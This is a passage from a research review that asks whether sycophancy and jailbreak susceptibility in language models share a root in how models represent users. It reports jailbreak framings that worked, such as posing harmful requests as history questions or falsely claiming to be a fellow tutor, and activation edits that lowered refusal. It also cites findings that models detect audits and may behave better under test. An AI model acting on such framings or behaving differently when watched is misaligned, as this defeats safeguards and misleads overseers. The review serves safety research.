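*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* summarizes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which covered both sycophancy and misuse. Anthropic used Claude-based agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations with each model. All the models were sycophantic at times, and some, most often Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, came to validate simulated users' delusions after first pushing back. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks.

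OpenAI (2025) didn't report on sycophancy in its half, but it ran two relevant tests of resistance. In the first, based on a benchmark called StrongREJECT, it presented 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, including translations, distracting instructions and changes of framing. In the second, it told the model to act as a math tutor who guides students without giving away the answer, then tried to talk it into giving the answer. The table combines the two companies' findings.

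| Model | Sycophancy | Help with misuse | StrongREJECT | Tutor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Least concern | Cautious | Strong | Strong |
| o4-mini | Some | Willing | Strong | Strong |
| GPT-4o | Some | Willing | Weaker | Weaker |
| GPT-4.1 | Among the worst | Willing | Weaker | Weaker |
| Claude Opus 4 | Among the worst | Mostly resistant | Strong | Far behind Sonnet 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Some | Cautious | Strong | Strong with reasoning off |

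The models' rankings for sycophancy and misuse only partly agree. GPT-4.1 did badly on both and o3 did well on both, as a common root would suggest. But Opus 4 was among the most sycophantic models and mostly resisted misuse, while o4-mini was willing to help with misuse but was not unusually sycophantic.

Misuse doesn't always require a jailbreak, though. The permissive models often complied with little more than a direct request, so Anthropic's result may reflect how much refusal training they had received more than how easily a false context could deceive them. For example, o4-mini helped readily in Anthropic's simulations but resisted most of OpenAI's jailbreaks.

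StrongREJECT is closer to the failure in question, but it mixes context-based jailbreaks with encodings and other tricks. OpenAI scored each model on the 10% of attempts that did the most harm. The four reasoning models were all fairly robust, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker. After checking the results by hand, OpenAI concluded that most of the small gap between its reasoning models and Claude came from mistakes by the automated grader. Some of Claude's apparent resistance also seemed to come from not understanding requests in less common languages.

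On StrongREJECT, the Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests presented as questions about history. This framing worked more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than on the Claude models, and less often on o3. It changes a request's apparent purpose, so it counts as a context-based jailbreak, though it reveals very little about the user.

The tutor test gives the best evidence about false contexts, and its results fit the sycophancy ranking better than the misuse results do. OpenAI's two reasoning models did very well, as did Sonnet 4 with reasoning off, which beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were weaker. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, the two models that most often validated delusions, were thus both outperformed, and the model with the least worrying sycophancy results was among the best. This mildly supports the common-root hypothesis. But the test covered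 only six models, and giving away a math answer harms no one, so it measures whether a model puts its instructions ahead of a user's claims rather than whether it refuses dangerous requests.

In the tutor test, every model resisted a set of far-fetched stories, such as being told that it had won an award that let it break the rules. Believable changes of role or setting worked much better, particularly with a hint of authority or urgency. In the most successful prompt, which fooled all but one of the models, the user calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor reviewing the model's teaching. That believability mattered so much counts against simple cue sensitivity and is consistent with models estimating who the user is and what they need the answer for.

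The two best models were susceptible to different false contexts. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to outside authority and to sympathy, such as a student with an urgent deadline, but was more likely to accept that the tutoring rules had changed or that the user was a colleague. OpenAI's o3 showed the reverse pattern. Susceptibility to false contexts may therefore be several weaknesses rather than one, which makes it less likely that a single tendency explains all of them as well as sycophancy.

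Both companies warned against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to score the conversations, and its setup may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. OpenAI used its own tests with few changes and said they didn't allow exact comparisons between the companies' models.

### From one release to the next

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and often comparing the results with those of earlier models. The table shows three upgrades for which the developer reported on both sycophancy and harmful requests.

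| Upgrade | Sycophancy | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.5 | Better (70–85% lower across the 4.5 models) | Test saturated at 99.78% |
| Earlier OpenAI models → GPT-5 | Better | Better |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 → Sonnet 5 | Much better | Mostly better, with two slight regressions |

*RLHF Yes-Men Claims v3* (2026) reports the first sycophancy figure, which comes from Anthropic. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Opus 4.5 handled 99.78% of openly harmful requests properly, so the test had almost no room to show further improvement. Opus 4.5 also refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1. Both rates are tiny, but the increase could mean that the model simply became less accommodating. OpenAI says GPT-5 is substantially less sycophantic and more resistant to misuse, and attributes part of the greater resistance to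 its new method of rewarding safe output.

Sonnet 5 is the most informative of the three. Anthropic found it markedly less sycophantic and more robust to misuse than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefill, where someone else writes the beginning of the model's reply. A harmful system prompt can change the apparent setting of a request, much as a context-based jailbreak does, so one weakness related to false contexts grew slightly even as sycophancy fell. This is only weak evidence against a common root, because the regression was minor and a system prompt normally comes from the business deploying the model rather than the user.

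In Keough's audit, the Gemini models also moved in the same direction on both measures from one generation to the next. This is weaker evidence of a common root than it looks, because developers are trying to reduce both failures, and both would tend to fall together even if they had separate causes. After the GPT-4o incident, for example, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release.

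Both failures getting worse at once would be stronger evidence of a common root, because no developer aims for that. The closest recent case is Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 and more readily accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. It was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often following system prompts that told it to assert something it knew was false, if the falsehood seemed fairly harmless. All these differences involve yielding to someone else, as one would expect from a tendency to satisfy people. But obeying an instruction to state a falsehood differs from telling users what they hope to hear, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 belong to different model lines.

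Claude Opus 5.5, the next release in the Opus line, was also somewhat more permissive. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it gave slightly fewer harmless replies than Opus 5 to single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal drugs. As a coding and computer-use agent, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model tested and refused malicious requests least often. In longer conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but those about surveillance and influence operations worse. A single "harm" score would combine these opposite changes, so comparing it with sycophancy scores for the same two models would be hard to interpret.

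### Classifiers and other confounds

Many companies now run separate classifiers alongside a chatbot, which check conversations for dangerous content and can stop the model from answering. These make jailbreaks less likely to succeed without changing the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one example. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that pass queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. They make Fable harder to misuse on those topics, but someone asking for feedback on a poem would talk to the same model either way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newest pair.

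Suppose the model alone would grant a share a of disguised harmful requests, and the classifier blocks a share c of those. The attack success rate that an outside tester sees is then

a(1 − c)

In a hypothetical case where a is 20% and c is 90%, the tester sees a rate of 2%. If a rises to 30% and c to 95% in the next release, the visible rate falls to 1.5%, even though the model has become easier to fool. If sycophancy rose over the same period, the tester would wrongly conclude that the two failures had moved in opposite directions. Comparing them therefore requires testing the model without its classifiers, as Anthropic did for much of the Mythos 5.1 card and as both companies partly did in their joint exercise.

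For both failures, scores for a chatbot on its website aren't interchangeable with scores for the model behind it, because the website adds a system prompt. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests, compared with the same model without a system prompt. In April 2025, OpenAI made an emergency edit to its system prompt to try to reduce sycophancy before it had replaced the model.

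Test sets also change between releases, so sycophancy scores from different cards are comparable only if the tests were the same. For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. It warned that the absolute scores partly reflect the mix of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. Sycophancy also varies by topic in ordinary use. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic reports sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and describes these two subjects as exceptions. A test with few such conversations could make the same model look much less sycophantic.

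Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's estimates of how often a model internally treats an audit as a test and lets this affect a substantive choice: 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If models behave better when they suspect a test, scores for sycophancy and misuse could improve together while behavior in normal use stays the same. cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behavior, or even in which direction.

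### What would count against a common root

Despite these problems, deployed models could provide good evidence against the hypothesis. The most persuasive case would be an update that made a model much more sycophantic without making it easier to fool with a false context. To show this, researchers would have to compare how both versions respond to plain and disguised requests, with the same system prompt and no classifiers.

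The versions of GPT-4o before and after the update are obvious candidates for comparison. OpenAI added a reward for pleasing users, its accounts mention no change to refusal training, and the two versions were in use only days apart. If OpenAI still has both, it could compare them now. If sycophancy rose sharply but the effect of false contexts did not change, that would seriously weaken the version of the hypothesis in which a tendency to satisfy users drives both failures.

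A defender of the common-root view could still argue that strong refusal training had kept jailbreak susceptibility from rising. That would be reasonable for a single update, but much less so if, across many updates that made models more sycophantic, the effect of false contexts increased about as often as it decreased.

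## How models represent the user, and what happens when that is changed

Researchers with access to a model's activations can directly edit its representation of the user, which is a much narrower change than a product update. Several teams have done this, but none appears to have measured the effect on both sycophancy and jailbreaks.

### Reading a user model

Suppose someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. A model that gives the rate for the euro has apparently inferred that the person is French. In the Transluce report *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) call such an inference a revealed belief. They detect it by asking follow-up questions whose answers depend on it, such as where to renew a driver's license. A revealed belief need not be true. If a model takes a woman for a man and recommends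 clothes accordingly, the mistaken belief explains its behavior.

A representation counts as a user model in their sense only if it matches the revealed beliefs and editing it changes the model's behavior accordingly.

Choi and colleagues trained decoders, which are language models that answer plain-English questions about another model's activations, for two sizes of Llama-3.1. On real conversations, the decoder correctly named the gender that users had given in a survey 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model itself to guess. It matched the gender implied by the model's own later answers 73% of the time, so it seems to recover the model's guess, whether or not that guess is correct. A decoder that used one middle layer was often good enough for reading the activations, but steering the model reliably required a decoder that used every layer. Huang, Choi and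 colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, have since trained similar tools directly to predict a model's behavior from its activations.

Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found directions for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several open chatbots. Steering along them changed both the style and content of replies. Other parts of the user model may be harder to control. In *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), a probe could detect what the user believed to be true during a conversation, but steering didn't reliably change what the model did.

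Choi and colleagues mention sycophancy as one reason for wanting such tools. They argue that training on human ratings naturally leads language models to model the user, because replies tailored to the rater earn more reward. This is close to the common-root hypothesis. However, they evaluated their decoders on facts about a person, such as age group or occupation. What a person wants is harder to study, because a survey taken beforehand can't reveal what they hope to hear in a particular conversation.

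Viegas (2024), who worked on the study with Chen, raised the question in a talk of what a probe detects. If a user mentions owning a Rolls-Royce and a probe predicts that the user is wealthy, the probe may have picked up an attribute of the user or only an attribute of the words. Viegas called these possibilities a world model and a word model. The common-root hypothesis and cue sensitivity differ in much the same way.

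### Early evidence that the user's character affects refusal

The first detailed evidence about refusal came from Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking? User personas and the mechanics of latent misalignment*. They studied Llama 2 13B, a chat model now several generations old, using harmful requests reworded to be less blatant. The model normally answered 39% of these requests, but it answered 52% when the researchers edited its activations so that the user seemed less selfish. It answered fewer when they made the user seem antisocial.

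Claiming a good character in the prompt was much less effective. Only one pro-social self-description, curiosity, significantly raised the share of requests the model answered, while most antisocial self-descriptions lowered it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues speculate that the model was more skeptical of people who praised themselves than of people who admitted faults. If so, even this old model had a little of the motivational vigilance that Wu and colleagues find lacking.

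The researchers also had the model put some of its edited activations into words. When the edit made the user seem less selfish, the model explained a request for misinformation about a current event as an exercise in critical thinking. Nobody had offered that excuse, so the model had in effect supplied the false context itself. This suggests that changing the user model can have some of the same effect as a context-based jailbreak. The evidence is mostly individual examples, though the edit also made the model more likely to call the user's motives "good" than "bad".

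These results need some caution because the researchers counted a request as answered even if the reply only began to answer it or showed willingness to. Human raters applying this kind of standard also agreed only moderately, scoring 0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What models assume people want

The user model includes wanting reassurance as well as intent to do harm. Cheng and colleagues studied the former by asking models what they assumed about the user. In the open-ended version, the model listed three possible descriptions of the user with a probability for each. For prompts about personal problems and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12–16% of the outputs. For trivia questions, some of which included the user's own guess, "seeking confirmation" was among the most common. For ordinary chatbot conversations,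 the common phrases mostly concerned creative writing.

In the structured version, the model scored nine assumptions from 0 to 1. Five came from a psychological classification of the support people seek, and Cheng and colleagues added four that they expected to matter for sycophancy. The table gives average scores for Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and for ordinary chats. The last column shows how well a probe could predict Llama-3.3-70B's own score for each assumption from the model's activations.

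| Assumption about the user | Expected effect on sycophancy | Score, Reddit posts | Score, ordinary chats | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants emotional support | Raises it | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Wants company | Raises it | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Wants to belong to a group | Raises it | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Wants information or guidance | Lowers it | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Wants practical help | Lowers it | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
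| Wants validation | Raises it | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| Is right | Raises it | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Knows more than the model about the situation | Raises it | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Wants objectivity | Lowers it | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen prompt with a high score above one with a low score, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The scores for wanting information are nearly the same for the Reddit posts and ordinary chats. So the models seem to represent the posters as wanting both a verdict and comfort, rather than comfort alone. They also rate the posters as being in the right about as often as ordinary users, even though every poster in the set had been judged in the wrong.

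Cheng and colleagues trained the probes because a model might generate its stated assumptions only when asked. Average AUC was 0.81–0.85 for the 70B model, depending on which model had supplied the scores, and 0.72–0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated AUC separately within each dataset so that a probe couldn't score well just by distinguishing Reddit posts from trivia questions. They also tested the probes by adding a sentence telling the model that the user was or wasn't seeking a particular thing. The readings of 61 of the 63 probes moved significantly in the expected direction.

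### Steering the model's assumptions

Cheng and colleagues then steered both Llama models along the directions the probes had found, and a judge rated the replies for social sycophancy. When they strengthened the assumptions they expected to raise sycophancy, replies generally became more validating and less direct. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information made replies less validating and slightly more likely to challenge the user's framing.

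Strengthening the assumption about emotional support had the most consistent effect, steadily increasing validation with all seven probes for that assumption. Strengthening the assumption that the user was right had no consistent effect on validation. The model's estimate of what users want therefore seems to matter more for validation than its estimate of whether they are correct, as the common-root hypothesis would suggest.

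The size of these effects is hard to judge because Cheng and colleagues mostly report rank correlations, which measure how consistently sycophancy changes with steering strength. A correlation can be near 1 even when the total change is small, as it was for framing.

Making the model assume that the user wanted objectivity should have made its replies more direct, but it made them less direct. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weakening this assumption makes replies more opinionated and so more direct. Perhaps the model associates objectivity with presenting several sides and committing to none. But the steering direction may instead track a neutral writing style, in which case steering along it would change the model's tone but not its assumptions about the user.

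The researchers also trained probes on sycophancy itself. Steering with these reduced sycophancy by a similar amount but damaged the replies much more. In the worst case, a reward model's score for overall quality fell by more than half, compared with about 10% when they steered with assumptions. They conclude that assumptions about the user are an intermediate step in producing sycophantic replies. This is a reasonable reading, though the sycophancy probes may have done more damage simply because they picked up more unrelated features.

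Steering had much weaker effects on factual sycophancy. For most of the probes, it did not significantly change how much a user's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy. The exception was again objectivity-seeking, which made the model more sycophantic. Effects on the Cancer-Myth questions were also small, and strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the model worse at correcting false beliefs about cancer.

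Cheng and colleagues point out that changing a model's assumption about the user can't give it medical knowledge it lacks, and that their automated scoring of the trivia answers may contain errors. But the result also fits the finding by Shapira and colleagues that factual sycophancy depends rather little on the user's approval. If a model adopts a wrong answer because it treats the user's claim as evidence, changing its view of whether the user wants comfort shouldn't make much difference.

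### Conversations that spiral into delusion

Cheng and colleagues also applied their nine assumptions to eight real transcripts, each more than 500 turns long, from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm during conversations with chatbots. Three models scored the user on these assumptions throughout each conversation. All three gave higher scores to the assumptions expected to raise sycophancy than to those expected to lower it. The first group of scores rose over the course of the conversation in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both groups fell in Llama-3.3-70B, possibly because it handles long conversations less well.

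The transcripts can't establish that this is a feedback loop, in which the model assumes that the user needs support, supplies it, and so makes the user more dependent. People sliding into a delusion may have wanted more emotional support as the conversation went on. In that case the models were inferring the users' wants correctly, and the harm came from satisfying them. Results were similar but less consistent in a set of 180 simulated conversations, where assumptions about emotional support and companionship rose in all three models but the assumption that the user wanted validation fell in two.

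### The expectation gap

To test their idea that models carry over expectations from human conversation, Cheng and colleagues wrote 48 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same situation. One asked for an assessment, and the other sought reassurance (for example, by asking whether an outfit looked okay and adding "right?"). Some participants judged what the asker was seeking. Others imagined asking an AI the question and chose what they would expect from it.

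For questions that sought reassurance, participants chose emotional or esteem support 94% of the time in the human setting and 58% in the AI setting. On 50 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, the figures were 68% and 54%. Participants read questions that asked for an assessment as requests for information about 80% of the time in both settings. The models' assumptions resembled participants' choices in the human setting, with an average validation-seeking score of 0.83 for the reassurance questions.

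There does seem to be a gap, but part of it could come from the wording. Participants in the human setting judged what someone else sought, while those in the AI setting reported what they themselves would expect, and a person might want comfort from a chatbot without expecting any.

Correcting a model's estimate of how many users want reassurance from 94% to 58% might not stop the flattery, because 58% is still a majority. In the invented example of the short story, a model that maximized satisfaction would offer praise whenever more than about 54% of users wanted reassurance, so it would give the same reply with either estimate. The expectation gap can still explain why models overestimate how many people want comfort.

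### Compressing the user into a vector

The best evidence on jailbreaks comes from Holmov and colleagues. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses two frozen copies of the same model. The first copy reads a conversation. The second has to answer a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial, without seeing the conversation.

A small trainable component connects the two. It compresses the first copy's activations at one layer into a vector of 128 numbers and adds that vector, suitably transformed, to the second copy's activations. The researchers train this component, and nothing else, until the second copy gives the same answers the model gives when it has the whole conversation in front of it. The training minimizes

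L = E_{c,a} [ D_KL( b_a(c) ‖ b̂_a(c) ) ]

where c is a conversation and a is one of the 13 attributes. The model that sees the conversation assigns the probabilities b_a(c) to the possible answers, and the second copy assigns b̂_a(c). D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and E averages over conversations and attributes. Everything the second copy knows about the user has to pass through the 128 numbers, so they come to hold what the model believes about the user.

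The researchers also use the vector to change the model's belief about one attribute of the user, by adding the difference between the average vectors for two kinds of user. The table shows how often this edit changed the model's answer about that attribute, compared with the same kind of edit to the full activations and with random edits of the same size.

| Model | Edit to user vector | Edit to full activations | Random edit |
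|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The edits affect more than multiple-choice answers. Holmov and colleagues show that, with the same prompt, the edits can also change the protagonist of a story or the film a model recommends.

They also compared probes trained on natural conversation with probes trained on prompts that explicitly state something about the user, such as that the user doesn't have much money. Many earlier studies used such explicit statements. Probes trained on them read similar statements almost perfectly but did little better than chance on beliefs the model had formed from natural conversation. Probes trained on natural conversation transferred much better. This matters for jailbreaks because a cover story is often an explicit claim about who the user is. A model might represent "the user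 says they are a researcher" quite differently from "the user is a researcher", and if so, editing the second representation wouldn't show how the first works.

### Inferred intent and refusal

Holmov and colleagues tested refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured where 390 prompts from a set of forbidden questions fell along the direction from adversarial to benign intent. That position alone predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 88%.

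An AUC of 0.94 is impressive, but the prompts asked for different things. A model would probably infer worse intent from a more dangerous request, and it would also be more likely to refuse it because of its content, so the direction could predict refusal well without affecting it. Garg's standard would require comparing this AUC with how well the text of the request predicts refusal, and the AUC means less without that comparison.

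The editing experiment avoids this problem by keeping the requests the same. Without edits, the model refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers shifted its representation of the user from adversarial toward benign, it refused 62%. Changing its representation of the user's gender lowered refusals to 87%, as did random edits of the same size. About 11 points of the 36-point drop could therefore come from disturbing the activations in any way, which leaves roughly 25 for the shift from adversarial toward benign.

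The replies also became more specific, scoring 3.30 out of 5 after the intent edit, compared with 2.66 after random edits and 1.86 with no edit. Random edits thus account for a larger share of the change in specificity than of the change in refusals.

These results make it fairly clear that this model's representation of the user affects whether it refuses. But it isn't decisive, because the model still refused most of the requests however much the researchers changed that representation. The requests were also openly harmful, with no cover story. To connect the finding to context-based jailbreaks, researchers would have to show that a false context moves the user vector toward benign intent, and that moving the vector back restores the refusal.

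### Four attributes on one axis

Holmov and colleagues noticed that intent is hard to separate from some other attributes. The direction from adversarial to benign intent is nearly the same as the directions from skeptical to trusting of AI, from low to high tolerance of its errors, and from a hostile to a conversational style. Their average cosine similarity was 0.91 across the three models, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

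A single axis in the model's representation of the user runs from hostile and suspicious to friendly and trusting, and moving toward the friendly end weakens refusal. If the model also agreed more with users at that end, this representation could be a common root of sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility.

But someone who trusts a chatbot may want the correct answer rather than agreement. The attribute closest to sycophancy is whether the user seeks truth, confirmation or persuasion. Holmov and colleagues measured it, but it isn't one of the four that line up.

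The overlap also complicates the refusal result. An edit toward benign intent is almost the same as an edit toward politeness or trust, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made the model more willing to help. The gender control doesn't separate them. A better control would be a pleasant attribute unrelated to intent, such as the user being excited.

### What else an edit might change

People who want comfort write differently from people who want facts, so a direction that separates the two groups may partly capture their vocabulary and tone. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have found a unique internal assumption. They also checked whether steered models describe the user differently when asked, as they should if steering really changes an assumption. The results give some reason for concern, because the descriptions changed as expected for 17 of 27 probes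 in the 70B model but for only 15 of 36 in the 8B model.

A similar worry is that Holmov and colleagues' direction for intent could also reflect style. Roughly half of their training data was real chatbot conversations and half was adversarial prompts from a separate collection, and the two probably differ in style as well as intent. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' directions did mix form with meaning. They were built from yes-or-no questions, and those built from "yes" answers resembled one another whatever the questions were about. Making the model represent the user as more altruistic should have had a similar effect to making it represent the user as less selfish, but it didn't.

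*Leakage between attributes.* When Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's answers about the other 12 changed 37% of the time on average. That is well below the 78% for the attribute they meant to change, but high enough that an edit to intent might also alter the user's apparent mood or expertise. Leakage matters for the common-root hypothesis because it could make two separate representations look like one. If an edit to intent also changed whether the user seemed to want reassurance, refusal and flattery would both shift, even if each depended on a different attribute.

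Holmov and colleagues studied only small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested refusal in just one. The largest model that Cheng and colleagues steered had 70 billion. Current frontier chatbots may represent users in more detail, or those representations may have less effect on whether they refuse. Some behavioral evidence suggests that the user still matters in frontier models. Zhong and colleagues found that these models can be less suspicious of borderline requests when they recognize the user as a particular AI researcher. Outside researchers can't edit the activations of closed models, so the companies that own them would have to run the experiments.

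### The missing experiment

Separate editing studies support each half of the hypothesis. Changing what a model assumes users want affects social sycophancy, and changing what it infers about their intentions affects refusal. But no published study seems to have edited a single representation of the user and measured both sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, come closest to testing this question, but they changed a representation of the assistant's behavior, not of the user. In three Qwen3.5 models, they found a direction that is more active when the model writes a sycophantic reply than when it writes an independent one. They then added this direction while training the models on sycophantic replies, so that the models would have less of the behavior left to learn. Once they stopped adding it, the largest model was 62%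 less sycophantic than one trained in the ordinary way, but it refused only 2.1% more direct harmful requests, and the smallest model refused fewer.

When the user pressed the model to comply, however, ordinary training on sycophantic replies greatly weakened refusal. Selected versions of the largest model trained with the added direction recovered about 95% of this loss. This suggests that a tendency to please matters for harmful requests mainly when the user makes it clear that they want to be pleased. But pressing a model to comply is different from giving it a false context. Also, one of the seven kinds of prompt used to find the direction was harmful requests, so the direction may already have included some willingness to comply.

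Much of what the missing experiment requires already exists. Cheng and colleagues and Holmov and colleagues both worked with Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers could strengthen that model's assumption that the user wants emotional support and test whether disguised harmful requests succeed more often. They could also shift inferred intent toward benign and test whether the model becomes more validating. Holmov and colleagues' vector would also let them edit intent directly from truth-seeking to confirmation-seeking, which is probably the change most relevant to sycophancy.

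If each edit affected only the failure already linked to it, the two failures would depend on different parts of the user model, and "common root" would be misleading. If both edits affected both failures and the control edits did not, the hypothesis would be much better supported than it is now, provided that readings of the other attributes ruled out leakage.

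## How models represent refusal and sycophancy

A user model can affect refusal and agreement only through the parts of the network that produce them. If those parts overlap, one change in the user model could easily alter both behaviors. If they are separate, sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility could still have a common cause, but it would have to act earlier in the computation.

A refusal direction is usually the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. To find a sycophancy direction, researchers compare activations on sycophantic replies, or on instructions to be sycophantic, with activations on honest ones. A direction controls a behavior if changing the activations along it changes how often the behavior occurs.

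### Control and normal use

Being able to control a model's behavior by steering along a direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. Steering might produce flattery through a different mechanism from the one that ordinarily produces it.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested for this in Qwen2.5-7B. They treated the model as a web of connections between its components and looked for circuits, which are sets of connections that can reproduce an effect without the rest. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, the model's position along the direction is the coordinate

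z = v · h

This coordinate is a single number, while the whole activation contains thousands. They searched separately for the earlier connections that set the coordinate and the later ones through which a change in it affects the reply.

For refusal, they disabled the 3,000 earlier connections that contributed most to the coordinate. The log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt fell from 4.94 to −9.73, while disabling random sets of connections made little difference. They then restored the coordinate to its original value at layer 15 and left everything else as it was. The log-odds rose to 4.10, so this one coordinate recovered

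(4.10 + 9.73) / (4.94 + 9.73) ≈ 94.2%

of the lost signal, using unrounded values.

For sycophancy, they ran each question twice, once telling the model to be sycophantic and once telling it not to be. They measured how far the instruction shifted the model's preference between a sycophantic answer and a normal one. In the sycophantic run, they replaced part or all of the layer-20 activation with values from the other run. Replacing the coordinate alone removed 29.7% of the shift, replacing everything except the coordinate removed 48.5%, and replacing the complete activation removed 80.8%.

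| Test | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier connections needed to rebuild the coordinate | 699 (0.3% of candidates) | 16,451 (6.3%) for a direction read from the prompt; no adequate set found for one read from the reply |
| Later connections that carry steering to the reply | 8,000 (4.1%) | 2,998 (4.3%) |
| Effect carried by the coordinate alone | 94.2% | 29.7% |
| Effect carried by the complete activation | 100% | 80.8% |

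Steering worked through a fairly small circuit in both cases. Steering against sycophancy lowered a judge's average score from 80.2 to 38.7. The score fell almost as far, to 39.4, when only the 2,998 selected connections could carry the change. But the sycophancy that the instruction produced depended mostly on information outside the steering direction. Refusal in this model seems to pass through a bottleneck, while sycophancy seems more spread out.

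However, the 94.2% and 29.7% figures are not directly comparable. In the refusal test, the researchers disabled connections chosen because they set the refusal coordinate, so restoring that coordinate was likely to reverse much of the effect. The sycophancy test changed an instruction, which can alter the whole activation. A fairer comparison would run harmful and harmless versions of a request and swap only the refusal coordinate between them. The sycophancy also came from an explicit instruction, so it may work differently from sycophancy that occurs when a user states a belief.

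Refusal and sycophancy could share an earlier cause even if models do organize them differently. An early representation of the user as friendly and trusting could lower the refusal coordinate and shift the many features that contribute to sycophancy. Researchers could test this by editing inferred intent, as Holmov and colleagues did, and measuring the change in both coordinates.

### Whether sycophancy is one thing

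If sycophancy is several behaviors, the common-root hypothesis might be true of only some of them. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* tests whether factual and opinion sycophancy share a representation. In each conversation, the assistant corrected a false claim or took a neutral stance on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. The researchers trained probes to detect when the model gave way in one kind of conversation, then tested them on the other. The table gives the probes' AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

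| Model | Trained on | Tested on factual | Tested on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Opinion and factual sycophancy look similar in Gemma, where their steering vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.84 and each vector changed both behaviors about equally well. In Llama, the similarity is −0.11. The opinion vector changed Llama's rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19.

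Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models in which Cheng and colleagues steered assumptions about the user. The steering affected social sycophancy much more than factual sycophancy, which is roughly what one would expect if the model represents different kinds of sycophancy separately. The same steering might affect both kinds in Gemma, but nobody seems to have tried it.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* compares agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise, using arithmetic and simple facts that the models had learned. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a similarity of 0.99 in the early layers, but this fell to 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's similarity to each of the other two stayed below 0.2 in every layer.

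Steering also seemed to separate the behaviors. Pushing Qwen3-30B toward sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behavior by 16.6 percentage points on average and the rates of the other two behaviors by 1.0 or less. But the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so a push toward agreement in general would also have raised only sycophantic agreement.

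A harder set of questions avoids this problem because the unsteered model agreed there with about half of users' false claims and only 6% of their true ones. Steering still changed the intended kind of agreement more than the other behaviors the researchers measured, 4.5 times as much for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 times as much for genuine agreement. The separation is probably real but less clean than the first experiment suggests.

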